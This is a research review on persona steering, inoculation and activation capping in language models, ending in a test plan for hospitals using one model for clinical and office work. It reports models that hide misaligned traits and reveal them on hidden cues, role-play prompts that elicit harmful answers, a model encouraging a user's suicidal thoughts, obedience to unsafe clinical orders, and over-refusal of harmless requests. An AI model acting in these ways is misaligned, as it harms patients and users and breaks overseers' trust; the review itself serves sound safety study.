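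Warmth and sycophancy show how much coupling can remain. The unsteered model scored 61.5 for warmth and 85.0 for sycophancy. Ordinary steering, meant to raise warmth and reduce sycophancy, lowered sycophancy to 51.5 but also lowered warmth to 30.0. The new method lowered sycophancy to 51.5 as well and left warmth at 43.0, still well below the unsteered score.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, train vectors in sequence instead of subtracting what they share. After training the vector for one trait, they steer the model with it at various strengths and train the next vector on a mixture of steered and unsteered activity. The second vector therefore has to work whether or not the first is active. In Llama 3 8B, this let them combine high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, while combining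 separately trained vectors made the text incoherent. They wanted the model to show several traits at once, and judged success by its answers to a personality questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues found with gambling games that such answers can change even when the risks a model takes do not.

The examples used to build the vectors may limit all of these methods. Ogasawara and colleagues designed each example to show either warmth or sycophancy, but when they plotted the model's activity, almost none of the examples were both warm and free of flattery. That makes it hard to find a direction for one trait without the other. FOCUS has a similar gap because it contrasts medical experts with non-experts. To separate medical knowledge from caution, researchers would need answers from doctors who are equally knowledgeable but send patients to hospital at different levels of risk.

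## What other methods keep a persona within its own domain?

FOCUS adds some expert persona to every answer. A more obvious way to keep a persona in its own domain is to switch it off everywhere else. Hu and colleagues tried this after finding how much personas can reduce accuracy. For each question, a yes-or-no gate in their system, PRISM, either turns on an adapter that reproduces the personas' behavior or uses the original model unchanged.

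### Switching the persona on only when it helps

PRISM needs no outside data, because the model produces its own training material in five stages:

1. The model writes questions that would suit each of the 12 personas.
2. It answers each question twice, once with the persona's description in the prompt and once without.
3. It compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
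4. The researchers train the gate to predict, from the question alone, whether the persona's answer won.
5. They train the adapter to produce the winning answers without the persona's description.

The double comparison in stage 3 replaced a simpler method, in which the model rated each answer separately and tended to score the longer one higher. Mistral chose the answers it gave as a mathematician in 68 of 100 cases, although an outside judge found that this persona lowered its maths score from 9.05 to 6.10.

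PRISM scored 73.5 overall on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, compared with 71.8 for the original model and 72.2 for prompts that matched an expert to each task. This score averages 15 results: eight kinds of conversation, four groups of knowledge questions and three sets of harmful requests. About three fifths of the gain over the original model came from better conversation scores and the rest from refusing more harmful requests, while the knowledge scores did not change.

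The gate seems to have protected Qwen's general knowledge. With the adapter always on, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 71.7% to 67.4%. With the gate, it stayed at 71.7%, because the gate turned the adapter on for only about 6% of those questions. It turned the adapter on for 73% to 78% of the harmful requests. In Llama and Mistral, however, leaving the adapter on lowered general knowledge accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so there was little loss for the gate to prevent.

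PRISM barely improved the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The gate left the adapter off for 97.6% of questions in one and 99.4% in the other, and their overall scores rose by 0.9 and 0.1 points.

Training takes only about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. But the gate makes the adapter harder to combine with others, because the usual merging methods are designed for adapters that are always on. The gate is also often wrong, with a final accuracy of 68.8%. A gate that never turned the adapter on would have been right for 53% of the training questions.

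PRISM would not keep a doctor persona's habits separate from a trader persona's. All 12 personas share one adapter, and the gate controls whether the model uses that adapter but cannot select one persona's habits within it. A question about stocks that turned the adapter on could bring out the doctor's caution along with the trader's expertise.

The gate might also turn on when it shouldn't. It uses the model's activity after the first layer, when the model has done little more than process the words. At that point, a nurse's question about a lethal dose could look much like a harmful request. Hu and colleagues tested refusals only on harmful requests, so they would not have noticed if PRISM had made the model refuse harmless questions like the nurse's.

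### Deciding first and speaking in character afterwards

A persona can't affect a decision that the model makes without it. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for small models that run on a laptop. The model first sees the user's latest request and a few facts about the user, and recommends an action. It then sees that recommendation and the whole conversation, and words the reply in the voice of an anime character, either Goku or Makima.

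The system was tested on two tasks. In one, a tired user plans to have three energy drinks before a pitch to investors, and the right advice is no caffeine, a 20-minute nap and cold water. In the other, a user asks whether a digital token could fall under US securities law, and the right advice is to stop promoting it, consult a lawyer and disclose the risk. A program scored each recommendation from 0 to 1, mostly by looking for words that matched the right actions.

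The recommendation was identical under both personas because the first step doesn't include the persona. When everything was done in one step, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 as Goku and 0.62 as Makima, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 0.45 and 0.53. Those differences could be noise, since each score is an average of ten runs.

Splitting the steps helped most in long conversations full of misleading advice. Llama's one-step score fell from 0.67 to 0.15, the lowest possible for an answer without the required structure, while its two-step score stayed at 0.66. Most of that fall was due to format, because in 95% of the longest conversations the one-step model chatted in character and never produced the required structured recommendation. When the researchers scored all of the text regardless of format, the one-step score fell from 0.78 to 0.38. The split gave Llama no advantage in short, clean conversations.

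The user sees only the output of the second step, which still depends heavily on the persona. In clean conversations, Gemma mentioned 73% of the required actions as Goku but only 7% as Makima. Llama mentioned 77% as Goku and 50% as Makima. A medical system built this way could make the same careful decision under every persona and still leave the warning out of its reply.

The test also provides little evidence about how well a model's own decisions reach the user, because fixed rules supplied the required actions in both tasks. For example, one rule triggered the advice against caffeine when poor recovery was combined with a plan to have caffeine. The model's own recommendation would have reached the second step only if no rule had applied. The experiment used two tasks, two characters and adapters trained on 20 examples each, so it demonstrates the design more than it measures how well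 the design works.

A mistake in the setup shows how easily advice can cross domains. Makima's prompt still had an old instruction to mention caffeine, a nap and cold water, and Llama as Makima mentioned at least one of them in 9 of 20 replies to the legal question.

The design has two main drawbacks. A reply took 28 seconds instead of 18 on the researchers' laptop, and the first step leaves out anything useful in the conversation history. In one set of misleading conversations, Llama's recommendations were better when the first step included the history (0.80 versus 0.66), because the history also contained some of the right advice. If a patient had mentioned chest pain ten messages earlier, the first step would miss it unless someone had put chest pain on the list of facts to pass on.

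The first step can also have its own tendencies. Nakatsu and Wang used the same "Mental Coach" adapter for the sleep question and the legal one, so any caution the adapter had learned could affect both.

### Stopping training from teaching the wrong trait

Training only a model's last layers can limit how far a strong persona spreads, but it also limits useful skills. Other methods are meant to teach a model one trait without teaching it another.

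Inoculation prompting keeps a persona within its own domain by means of a sentence that the developer adds during training and later removes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model often used capitals but answered in English.

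Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence works because it makes the Spanish in the training examples unsurprising. Training changes a model more when the examples differ more from what it would have written, and a model told to speak Spanish would have written Spanish anyway. In an experiment with insecure code, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked, while a similar prompt that left it out did not.

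Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a persona vector instead of a sentence. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activity during fine-tuning, but not when the model is in use.

Suppose that a set of medical answers has a caution level of 5 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training would raise the model to 5. If a prompt or vector already lifts it to 5 during training, training leaves the weights unchanged, and the model returns to 2 when the developer removes the lift. If the lift is to 7, training pushes the model down by 2, so removing the lift leaves it at 0, bolder than it was before. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), report a case of this kind of overshoot. In another of their tests, where training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief, inoculating against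 brevity kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

Concept ablation fine-tuning works the other way round, by taking the trait away during training. The developer finds directions in the model's activity that represent the unwanted concept and removes the activity along them at each training step:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Here $h$ is the activity and the columns of $Q$ are the unwanted directions, which are perpendicular to one another and each of length 1. FOCUS applies the same subtraction to its vectors. During training, the model has to learn the task without using those directions, and the developer stops removing them afterwards. A person or another model has to read examples and judge which directions match the concept.

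*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments with models from several families. In each experiment, the training data showed one trait to keep and one to avoid. One experiment used dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to speak French without becoming broadly misaligned.

On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering had a better trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than concept ablation did. Inoculation prompting did badly when a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. For example, asking for hate speech couldn't inoculate a model that refused to write it.

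Riché and colleagues therefore proposed a third kind of inoculation. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. This suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than the other methods, but the model also kept less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The wide margins of error make the size of any advantage unclear.

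All of these methods separate one trait from another, whereas cross-domain coupling involves the same trait in two domains. A hospital wants its model to be cautious with patients and behave normally elsewhere, so removing what the medical answers teach about caution would also remove the caution it wants with patients.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the prompt was removed after training, the model still wrote insecure code, but it was much less misaligned in general than a model trained without the prompt. A prompt like "You are afraid of every kind of risk" might likewise let a model learn clinical caution without becoming timid everywhere, though none of these experiments tested this.

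### Suppressed traits can come back

Inoculation often hides a trait instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. They also did so in a substantial share of answers when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

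Mixing bad examples with ordinary ones has the same weakness. A model can look safe on the usual questions and misbehave when a question resembles its training data:

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% when a user was bored on a fishing trip |
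| GPT-4o, ordinary chat with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be in a code template |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing a class |

The last row weakens the evidence from Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which writing insecure code for a class seemed to cause no broad misalignment. It now seems some misalignment was present but needed a cue to appear. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

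Behaviour that depends on context can be useful to someone building a persona. A hospital, for example, would want a model that acts as a cautious doctor only in medical conversations. Training the model on a mix of cautious medical answers and ordinary answers about other subjects might produce this behaviour.

However, the cues can be crude. One of the fish-recipe questions, "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?", is about money, yet 4.3% of GPT-4o's answers to it were misaligned, compared with 0% when the question didn't mention the maritime industry. A medical persona trained this way might appear whenever a question mentions medicine, even if it is about investing.

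Cues can also come from the system prompt. Riché and colleagues found that, after inoculation prompting against dangerous sports advice, telling the model that it worked in an adventure sports shop could bring the misalignment back. Telling a model inoculated during medical training that it works in a clinic might have a similar effect. The basic version of their inoculation adapter created no new triggers like this in three experiments, possibly because the developer discards the part that the behaviour depended on. Gated versions kept more of the wanted trait but had some triggers.

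A developer may be able to look for dangerous prompts by examining the model's internal activity. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also produce activity more similar to that produced by the original inoculation prompt. Using an unusual phrase for the inoculation doesn't stop other prompts from bringing the behaviour back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used an invented word, but prompts that negated it or replaced it with ordinary English synonyms still often triggered misaligned behaviour.

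### The safety side effects of preventative steering

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves a model's general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Then they tested the models without the vector.

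This table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, got a harmful answer:

| Model | Hallucination training, no steering | Hallucination training, strength 3 | Sycophancy training, no steering | Sycophancy training, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

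Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than hallucination itself. In Llama, harmful answers fell by 39 points, but the model still scored 94.6% for hallucination.

The training data may be part of the explanation. Without any steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 61% of the requests after hallucination training but only 8% after sycophancy training, so learning to make things up seems to have weakened its refusals. The vector may have mostly prevented that damage.

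Llama is the exception with sycophancy. Steering cut its sycophancy score to 27.9%, the best result of the three models, but its harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On a different test, XSTest, Llama answered slightly fewer of the harmful questions (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). The tests disagreed more for the larger Qwen model, whose HarmBench result stayed the same while the share of harmful XSTest questions it answered rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be chance, but the drops after hallucination training are too large and consistent to be chance.

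None of this showed up on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the researchers changed the steering strength.

The drop in harmful answers may not be an improvement, because Tang and colleagues left out XSTest's harmless questions. The steered models weren't refusing everything, since the larger Qwen still answered around 40% of the harmful XSTest questions after strong steering against hallucination. But they could have become much quicker to refuse, even when a nurse or a pharmacist asks a legitimate question, and a benchmark of harmful requests wouldn't detect those refusals.

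### Holding a model near its default

Activation capping works while the model is writing, and leaves the weights alone. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how far the model's activity extends towards the Assistant end of their axis. If the activity falls below the minimum, they push it back up:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activity's position along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the activity is at 2, the formula adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction. If the activity is at 7, the formula changes nothing, whereas ordinary steering would push in both cases.

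Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. They set the minimum at about the default Assistant's average position.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without an overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time on the three models tested, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of the prompts producing harmful answers. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum by trying many settings on the same kinds of tests, so a new set of prompts might show a smaller benefit.

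Capping is most useful when a model drifts out of character without anyone asking it to. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant persona while helping with code, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems. In one such conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this. Similar conversations could easily occur in a health service.

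The cap would probably have much less effect on an expert persona's attitude to risk. Since professional roles tend to lie near the Assistant end, a doctor or trader persona might rarely fall below the minimum. When it did, the cap would pull the model towards the default Assistant, whose own threshold may suit neither job.

### Scores that improve when a model is too cautious

Researchers have tested most of these methods on something outside the persona's domain, which is more than the FOCUS experiments did. None of the main experiments counted how often the model refused harmless requests. In fact, a model that became too cautious would often have scored better:

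| Method | What researchers tested beyond the intended trait or task | How too much caution could improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Conversation, general knowledge and harmful requests | More refusals count as better safety |
| Two-step replies | The same coach adapter on a health question and a legal one | Both right answers tell the user to stop |
| Inoculation and concept ablation | General questions unrelated to the training data | A needlessly timid answer isn't misaligned |
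| Preventative steering | General knowledge and harmful requests | More refusals count as fewer successful attacks |
| Activation capping | Four tests of ability and harmful role-play requests | More refusals count as fewer harmful answers |

The ability tests would detect a model that refused everything, but probably not one that had become overcautious about medicines, money or the word "kill". López-Ávila and colleagues' over-refusing model would have scored very well on a test that used only harmful requests.

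Adding XSTest's harmless questions would be an easy improvement, but it would cover only refusals. To find out whether any of these methods keeps a doctor's caution out of finance, researchers would also have to give the model investments to accept or turn down, which none of them has done.

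## What should a hospital or developer do when one model serves clinical and other tasks?

Nobody has shown that a gate, an adapter or a steering vector keeps a doctor persona's caution out of other work. A hospital that uses one model for several jobs therefore has to decide for itself how cautious the model should be in each job, then run its own tests.

### Why one threshold can't suit every task

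A hospital might use one model both to advise patients on whether to come to the emergency department and to place orders with suppliers. If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the model should tell a patient to come in when the chance of an emergency is above 5%. When placing orders, the model can pause and ask a member of staff to check. If a wrong order is about as bad as a needless interruption, it should pause only when the order is more likely than not to be wrong, a threshold of 50%.

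Suppose a persona shifts the model's threshold by 1.5 in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so they are 0 when $p$ is 50% and −2.94 when $p$ is 5%.

| Job | Right threshold | Shift | New log-odds | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier orders | 50% | 1.5 towards caution | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 18% |
| Emergency triage | 5% | 1.5 towards boldness | −2.94 + 1.5 = −1.44 | 19% |

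The overcautious model would pause any order with more than an 18% chance of being wrong. If 1,000 orders each had a 30% chance of being wrong, it would catch 300 mistakes and interrupt staff needlessly 700 times. The overbold model would keep patients at home if their risk of an emergency was between 5% and 19%. Among 1,000 such patients with an average risk of 10%, it would miss 100 emergencies.

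The shift is equivalent to misjudging the relative harm of the two errors by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The overly bold model acts as if a missed emergency were about four times as bad as a needless visit, when it is 19 times as bad.

A single compromise value for both jobs, halfway between 5% and 50% in log-odds, would also be about 19%, so it would cause both kinds of error even without a persona.

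Even clinical tasks differ too much to share a single threshold. An emergency persona that helps with strokes can do badly with routine complaints.

### General models already err in both directions

Several studies from 2026 found models doing too much in medicine, too little, or both. None isolates a persona as the cause, so they describe the models' ordinary habits, which a persona would add to.

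Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had models draft replies to messages that patients had sent to their doctors. This table gives the average for three small open models, with no adaptation, with a prompt explaining what good replies contain, and after fine-tuning on 144,000 real conversations:

| Replies that contain | Clinicians | No adaptation | Explanatory prompt | Fine-tuning |
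|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% |
| A medical plan, such as a test or treatment | 19% | 82% | 79% | 26% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| A backup plan in case symptoms appear or get worse | 22% | 18% | 18% | 2% |

The unadapted models assessed and planned far more often than the clinicians, and hardly ever asked a question first. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, told Connecticut Public that clinicians are much more cautious before they diagnose or suggest a treatment (*Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*).

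Over-treatment is an inference from these counts, because the researchers didn't check whether any particular treatment was unnecessary. A plan to order a blood test is also quite different from a plan to start a drug, and clinicians disagreed about when a reply should include a plan.

Fine-tuning made the models more restrained about treatment, removing most of the extra assessments and plans. But it also removed nearly all of the backup plans, such as telling a patient to call if they feel dizzy, which left the models less careful about what might go wrong afterwards.

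A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* counted both kinds of error. According to *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a Russian news report, researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit gave six commercial models 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against needless medical procedures. They paired each scenario in which the patient didn't need a test or treatment with a similar one in which the patient did. For example, a young man whose back hurts after he lifts furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may well need one.

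The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and advised against necessary care in 0.6%. Those rates imply a $d'$ of about 4.1, which is excellent skill, and a criterion of about −0.45, which is a moderate lean towards recommending care. That lean may be right if missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a needless scan.

Most of the unnecessary care involved two tests. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the models recommended needless electrocardiograms for low-risk patients in 28.3% of answers, and needless ultrasounds for small thyroid nodules in 42.8%. If each of the 15 recommendations had the same number of cases, these two account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points. American medical societies disagree about whether to examine such small nodules, so whether some of these answers count as errors depends on which guideline the hospital follows.

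In a *Nature Medicine* study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health misjudged both emergencies and non-urgent cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. The tool missed about half of the emergencies and got only 35% of the non-urgent cases right, as the physician Bobby Dubois notes in *I Invented a Headache to Test AI*. If "non-urgent" was the lowest level available, all the errors on those cases were over-triage.

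Making such a tool more cautious in every case would help with emergencies but send even more non-urgent patients for care they don't need. The tool has at least two thresholds, and it seems to need a higher one for advising any care and a lower one for advising a trip to hospital.

Over-refusal is harder to define, because researchers use the word for different things. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, asked two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to check proposed treatments for 500 invented lung cancer patients. In 60 cases, the evidence supported the drug, but the patient was so frail or had received so much treatment already that an oncologist needed to review the plan. The correct label was "partially supported", and the models failed to give it in 83% to 100% of these cases, depending on the setup.

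The researchers call this over-refusal, but in one setup with a 100% failure rate, GPT-4o labelled 31 of the treatments "supported" and 29 "unsupported", so it was too lenient about as often as it was too strict. The same setup scored 90.1 out of 100 on the researchers' overall safety measure, so a hospital couldn't tell from either the failure rate or the safety score which way the model errs. For refusals in the usual sense, Ashrafi and colleagues cite CARES, an earlier benchmark in which models both obeyed harmful medical requests and refused safe ones.

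### Do short safety reminders help?

A short reminder in the prompt made models choose fewer harmful actions in a large trial by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The preprint, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, reports that harmful choices across 20 models fell from 16.6% without a reminder to 10.1% with one. According to Market Business News, the rate fell in 19 of them.

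Each case included an unsafe request, such as to skip follow-up blood tests to reduce the workload. The researchers wrote 50 templates, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to expand them into 501 cases, and adapted another 100 cases from real discharge notes. In some versions, a senior doctor ordered the model to comply, offered to take the blame or threatened a bad evaluation. The reminders told the model to follow policy, reduce risk or verify the instructions, and to escalate if something was wrong.

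The trial couldn't detect excess caution. Omar's supplement to *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* shows that every case had two harmful options and two safe ones, and that doing as asked was never right, so a model that escalated every request would have got a perfect score.

The supplement's full counts do give a hint of the cost. These are the results without any added pressure:

| Choice | Invented cases, no reminder | Invented cases, reminder | Discharge cases, no reminder | Discharge cases, reminder |
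|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.6% | 6.6% | 48.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe, usually without escalating | 61.6% | 51.1% | 27.7% | 40.1% |
| Safe, usually by escalating | 28.8% | 42.4% | 23.8% | 37.9% |

In the invented cases, harmful choices fell by 3 points while the last option rose by almost 14, so most of that rise must have come from cases where the models would otherwise have chosen the other safe action. In the discharge cases, where the models had done much worse, harmful choices fell by almost 27 points and both safe options became more common. A reminder therefore seems most worthwhile when a model often makes harmful choices, since it may mainly add work for senior staff when the model already does well.

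Escalating wasn't a mistake in any of these cases, so the rise doesn't prove that the reminders made the models too cautious. In the care-robot benchmark, however, reminders to be responsible made one medical model refuse nearly all harmless instructions.

To find out, a hospital could add reasonable requests that resemble the unsafe ones. For example, "Skip the blood test" is dangerous if a patient's liver results are overdue but sensible if the laboratory ran the same test that morning. The hospital should also test the reminder on office work, because a system prompt that covers every service would apply it there too.

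The trial also provides little evidence about personas, because it had no version without a role for comparison. Even the version without pressure told the model that it was a member of hospital staff.

### Why an old test doesn't cover a new model or wording

A hospital that has measured a persona's effects once may want to rely on the result after changing the model or rewriting the prompt. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results still hold after these changes, for 57 personal attributes including age, religion and tolerance for risk. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a later version trained to follow instructions.

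Every question had two possible answers, A and B. The researchers measured the log-odds of A over B, changed one attribute in the prompt, and measured again. The difference is the persona effect. They then looked for the number, called a gain, that turns the effect in the base model into the effect in the trained one:

$$\text{effect after training} \approx g \times \text{effect before training}$$

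If describing someone as comfortable with risk raises the log-odds of the bolder answer by 0.5 in the base model and by 1.0 in the trained model, the gain is 2. If every attribute had the same gain, a developer could measure a few attributes and work out the rest.

In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three types. Average effects ranged from 0.76 times their original size in one pair to 4.96 times in another.

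The researchers then tried to predict effects on new questions, scoring each method by the share of the effects' squared size it captured. In OLMo-3, separate gains fitted to the model's own answers captured 3.1 percentage points more than a single gain. Borrowing the pattern of gains from another pair and adjusting only its overall strength captured 1.8 points less than a single gain on average, and it did worse in 40 of the 42 possible borrowings.

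These differences are modest, but copying the effects themselves from one model to another without using the new model's base version was also unreliable, capturing a median of only 47%.

Rewording the prompts caused problems even within one model. Gains measured after the rewording predicted the new effects better than the old gains did in all six pairs the researchers tested. The old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that similarity came from their average level. With the average removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. A quick check that a persona "still works" could easily miss changes like these.

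Old measurements often remained useful when the researchers changed only the worked examples in the prompt or the country it mentioned.

A persona that strongly affects a model in a one-line test may do very little inside a hospital's long system prompt. In the base models, a trait that the researchers put into a full description of a person had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. Other instructions in a long prompt might also strengthen a persona's effect.

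Zhou and colleagues used constructed questions about opinions and decisions, and read the answers from the model's probabilities. They did not test clinical cases or expert personas. A physician persona might be more stable than the attributes they studied, but a hospital would need to measure this.

Ordinary caution also varies between models and over time. In the *Annals* study, one model recommended an unnecessary test in fewer than 10% of its answers to some disputed cases, while another did so in 80%. According to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, medical disclaimers became much less common in AI models' answers between 2022 and 2025. A hospital that tested its prompts on an older model and relied on those warnings could have lost them in an update.

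### A test plan

Before testing anything, the hospital has to write down what counts as an error in each task. Clinicians would choose the threshold for triage and the guideline for thyroid nodules, while office managers would decide how often the model may interrupt them. The two kinds of error might look like this:

| Task | Too little caution | Too much caution |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A patient who needs hospital care stays at home | A patient who could stay at home goes to hospital |
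| Replies to patients | The reply suggests a drug without asking about allergies | The reply refuses to explain a normal test result |
| Ordering tests | A patient misses a test they need | A patient has a test that can't help them |
| Supplier orders | A wrong order goes out | The model pauses a correct order |

The hospital would then test every persona on every task, including tasks the persona isn't meant for. It might compare the model without a persona to the same model acting as an emergency physician, a family doctor and an office assistant. Adding an irrelevant persona, such as a librarian, would help show whether any role has the same effect.

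Half of the cases in each task should call for action and half should not, and many should lie close to the threshold. Patients with a risk of about 10% would reveal the shift in the first example, because a model with a threshold of 5% would act on them and one with a threshold of 19% would not. A set of only heart attacks with a 60% risk and colds with a 1% risk would miss the shift, because both models would make the same decision every time.

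Each combination needs several wordings and repeated runs. Market Business News reports that in the Mount Sinai trial, only 80.4% of groups of ten identical runs gave the same kind of answer every time, and some of the others switched between safe and harmful choices. The wordings should include casual remarks by relatives, since a comment that the pain was probably a muscle strain made ChatGPT Health treat cases as less urgent.

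Testing five versions of the prompt (four personas and none) on four tasks, with 200 cases per task, three wordings and five runs, takes a manageable 60,000 answers. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues needed about 36,700 prompts per pair of models to update their measurements of all 57 attributes.

Running a model repeatedly doesn't make up for testing it on too few cases. The Mount Sinai trial produced ten million answers from only 601 cases. If a model misses 10 out of 100 emergencies, the standard error of its miss rate is 3 percentage points, no matter how many times the hospital repeats those 100 cases. Testing the same cases with and without the persona makes small differences easier to detect.

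If the physician persona makes the model pause more supplier orders, both wrong and correct, its caution has carried over. If the model pauses more correct orders but fewer wrong ones, it has mainly become worse at telling them apart. If the librarian persona has the same effect as the physician persona, the cause probably isn't specific to medicine.

The hospital can also estimate the size of the shift. It asks the model for the probability of harm in a separate conversation without the persona, then finds the probability at which the model acts half of the time, both with and without the persona. If that probability is 5% without the persona and 19% with it, the shift is 1.5 in log-odds. Asking for the probability of harm again with the persona shows whether the persona changed the model's estimate of the risk or only its response to it.

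Prepared cases can't replace a trial with real people. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the largest study so far of the public using language models for medical decisions, and reports inaccurate and inconsistent advice. About 1,300 people took part, and the triage advice was right only about 43% of the time, according to Dubois. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants left important details out of their first message. Even a model with the right threshold for referring patients can advise someone to stay home if they don't mention their chest pain.

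The hospital should repeat the fixed cases whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model. The Mount Sinai researchers also recommend automated safety tests before deployment and after each update, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. The trial with patients costs more, so perhaps the hospital should repeat it only after a large change.

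### Separate models, separate prompts or one shared prompt

Using one system prompt for every service is the riskiest arrangement because it applies the same persona and reminders to every task. Its only real advantage is easier maintenance.

Separate models offer the strongest protection against coupling caused by fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tunes a medical persona into one copy of a model and uses another copy for office work, the training can't affect the office copy. But the hospital then has two systems to test and update, and it may still choose the wrong model for medicine.

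A model specialised for medicine isn't necessarily more cautious than a general one. In one test from *CLINIC*, the prompt told models not to answer if they were unsure. In the group of languages that includes Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, three specialised medical models declined to answer in 40% to 42% of cases. The ten general models declined in 71% to 95%, even though some of them were much smaller. The medical models clearly answered more readily, but the general models weren't necessarily better judges of their own knowledge, because a model could score well by declining too often.

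Setting a model up for one task can still improve its work on that task. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared draft replies from two models managed by a hospital with drafts from the tool built into Epic's patient-record software. They rated the drafts from the hospital's models higher and expected to edit them less. The gap was smaller for correctness than for completeness and empathy. The study covered only 51 messages and didn't measure caution.

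Most hospitals should probably start with one general model and a separate prompt for each task. This is cheap, and a prompt for one service doesn't affect another. The prompt should state how harmful each of the two errors is instead of relying on a job title. Stating this improved GPT-5-mini's triage, whereas the words "cautious" and "bold" had erratic effects on medical models. Separate weights make more sense once a developer wants to fine-tune a strong persona.

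For yes-or-no decisions, the hospital can keep the decision threshold outside the model. The model estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary software compares it with 5% for triage or 50% for supplier orders. Staff can see and adjust the threshold, and a persona can't change it. The persona could still distort the estimate, so the hospital would have to check the probabilities against what happened to patients. An external threshold also doesn't help with free text, such as a reply that leaves out a warning.

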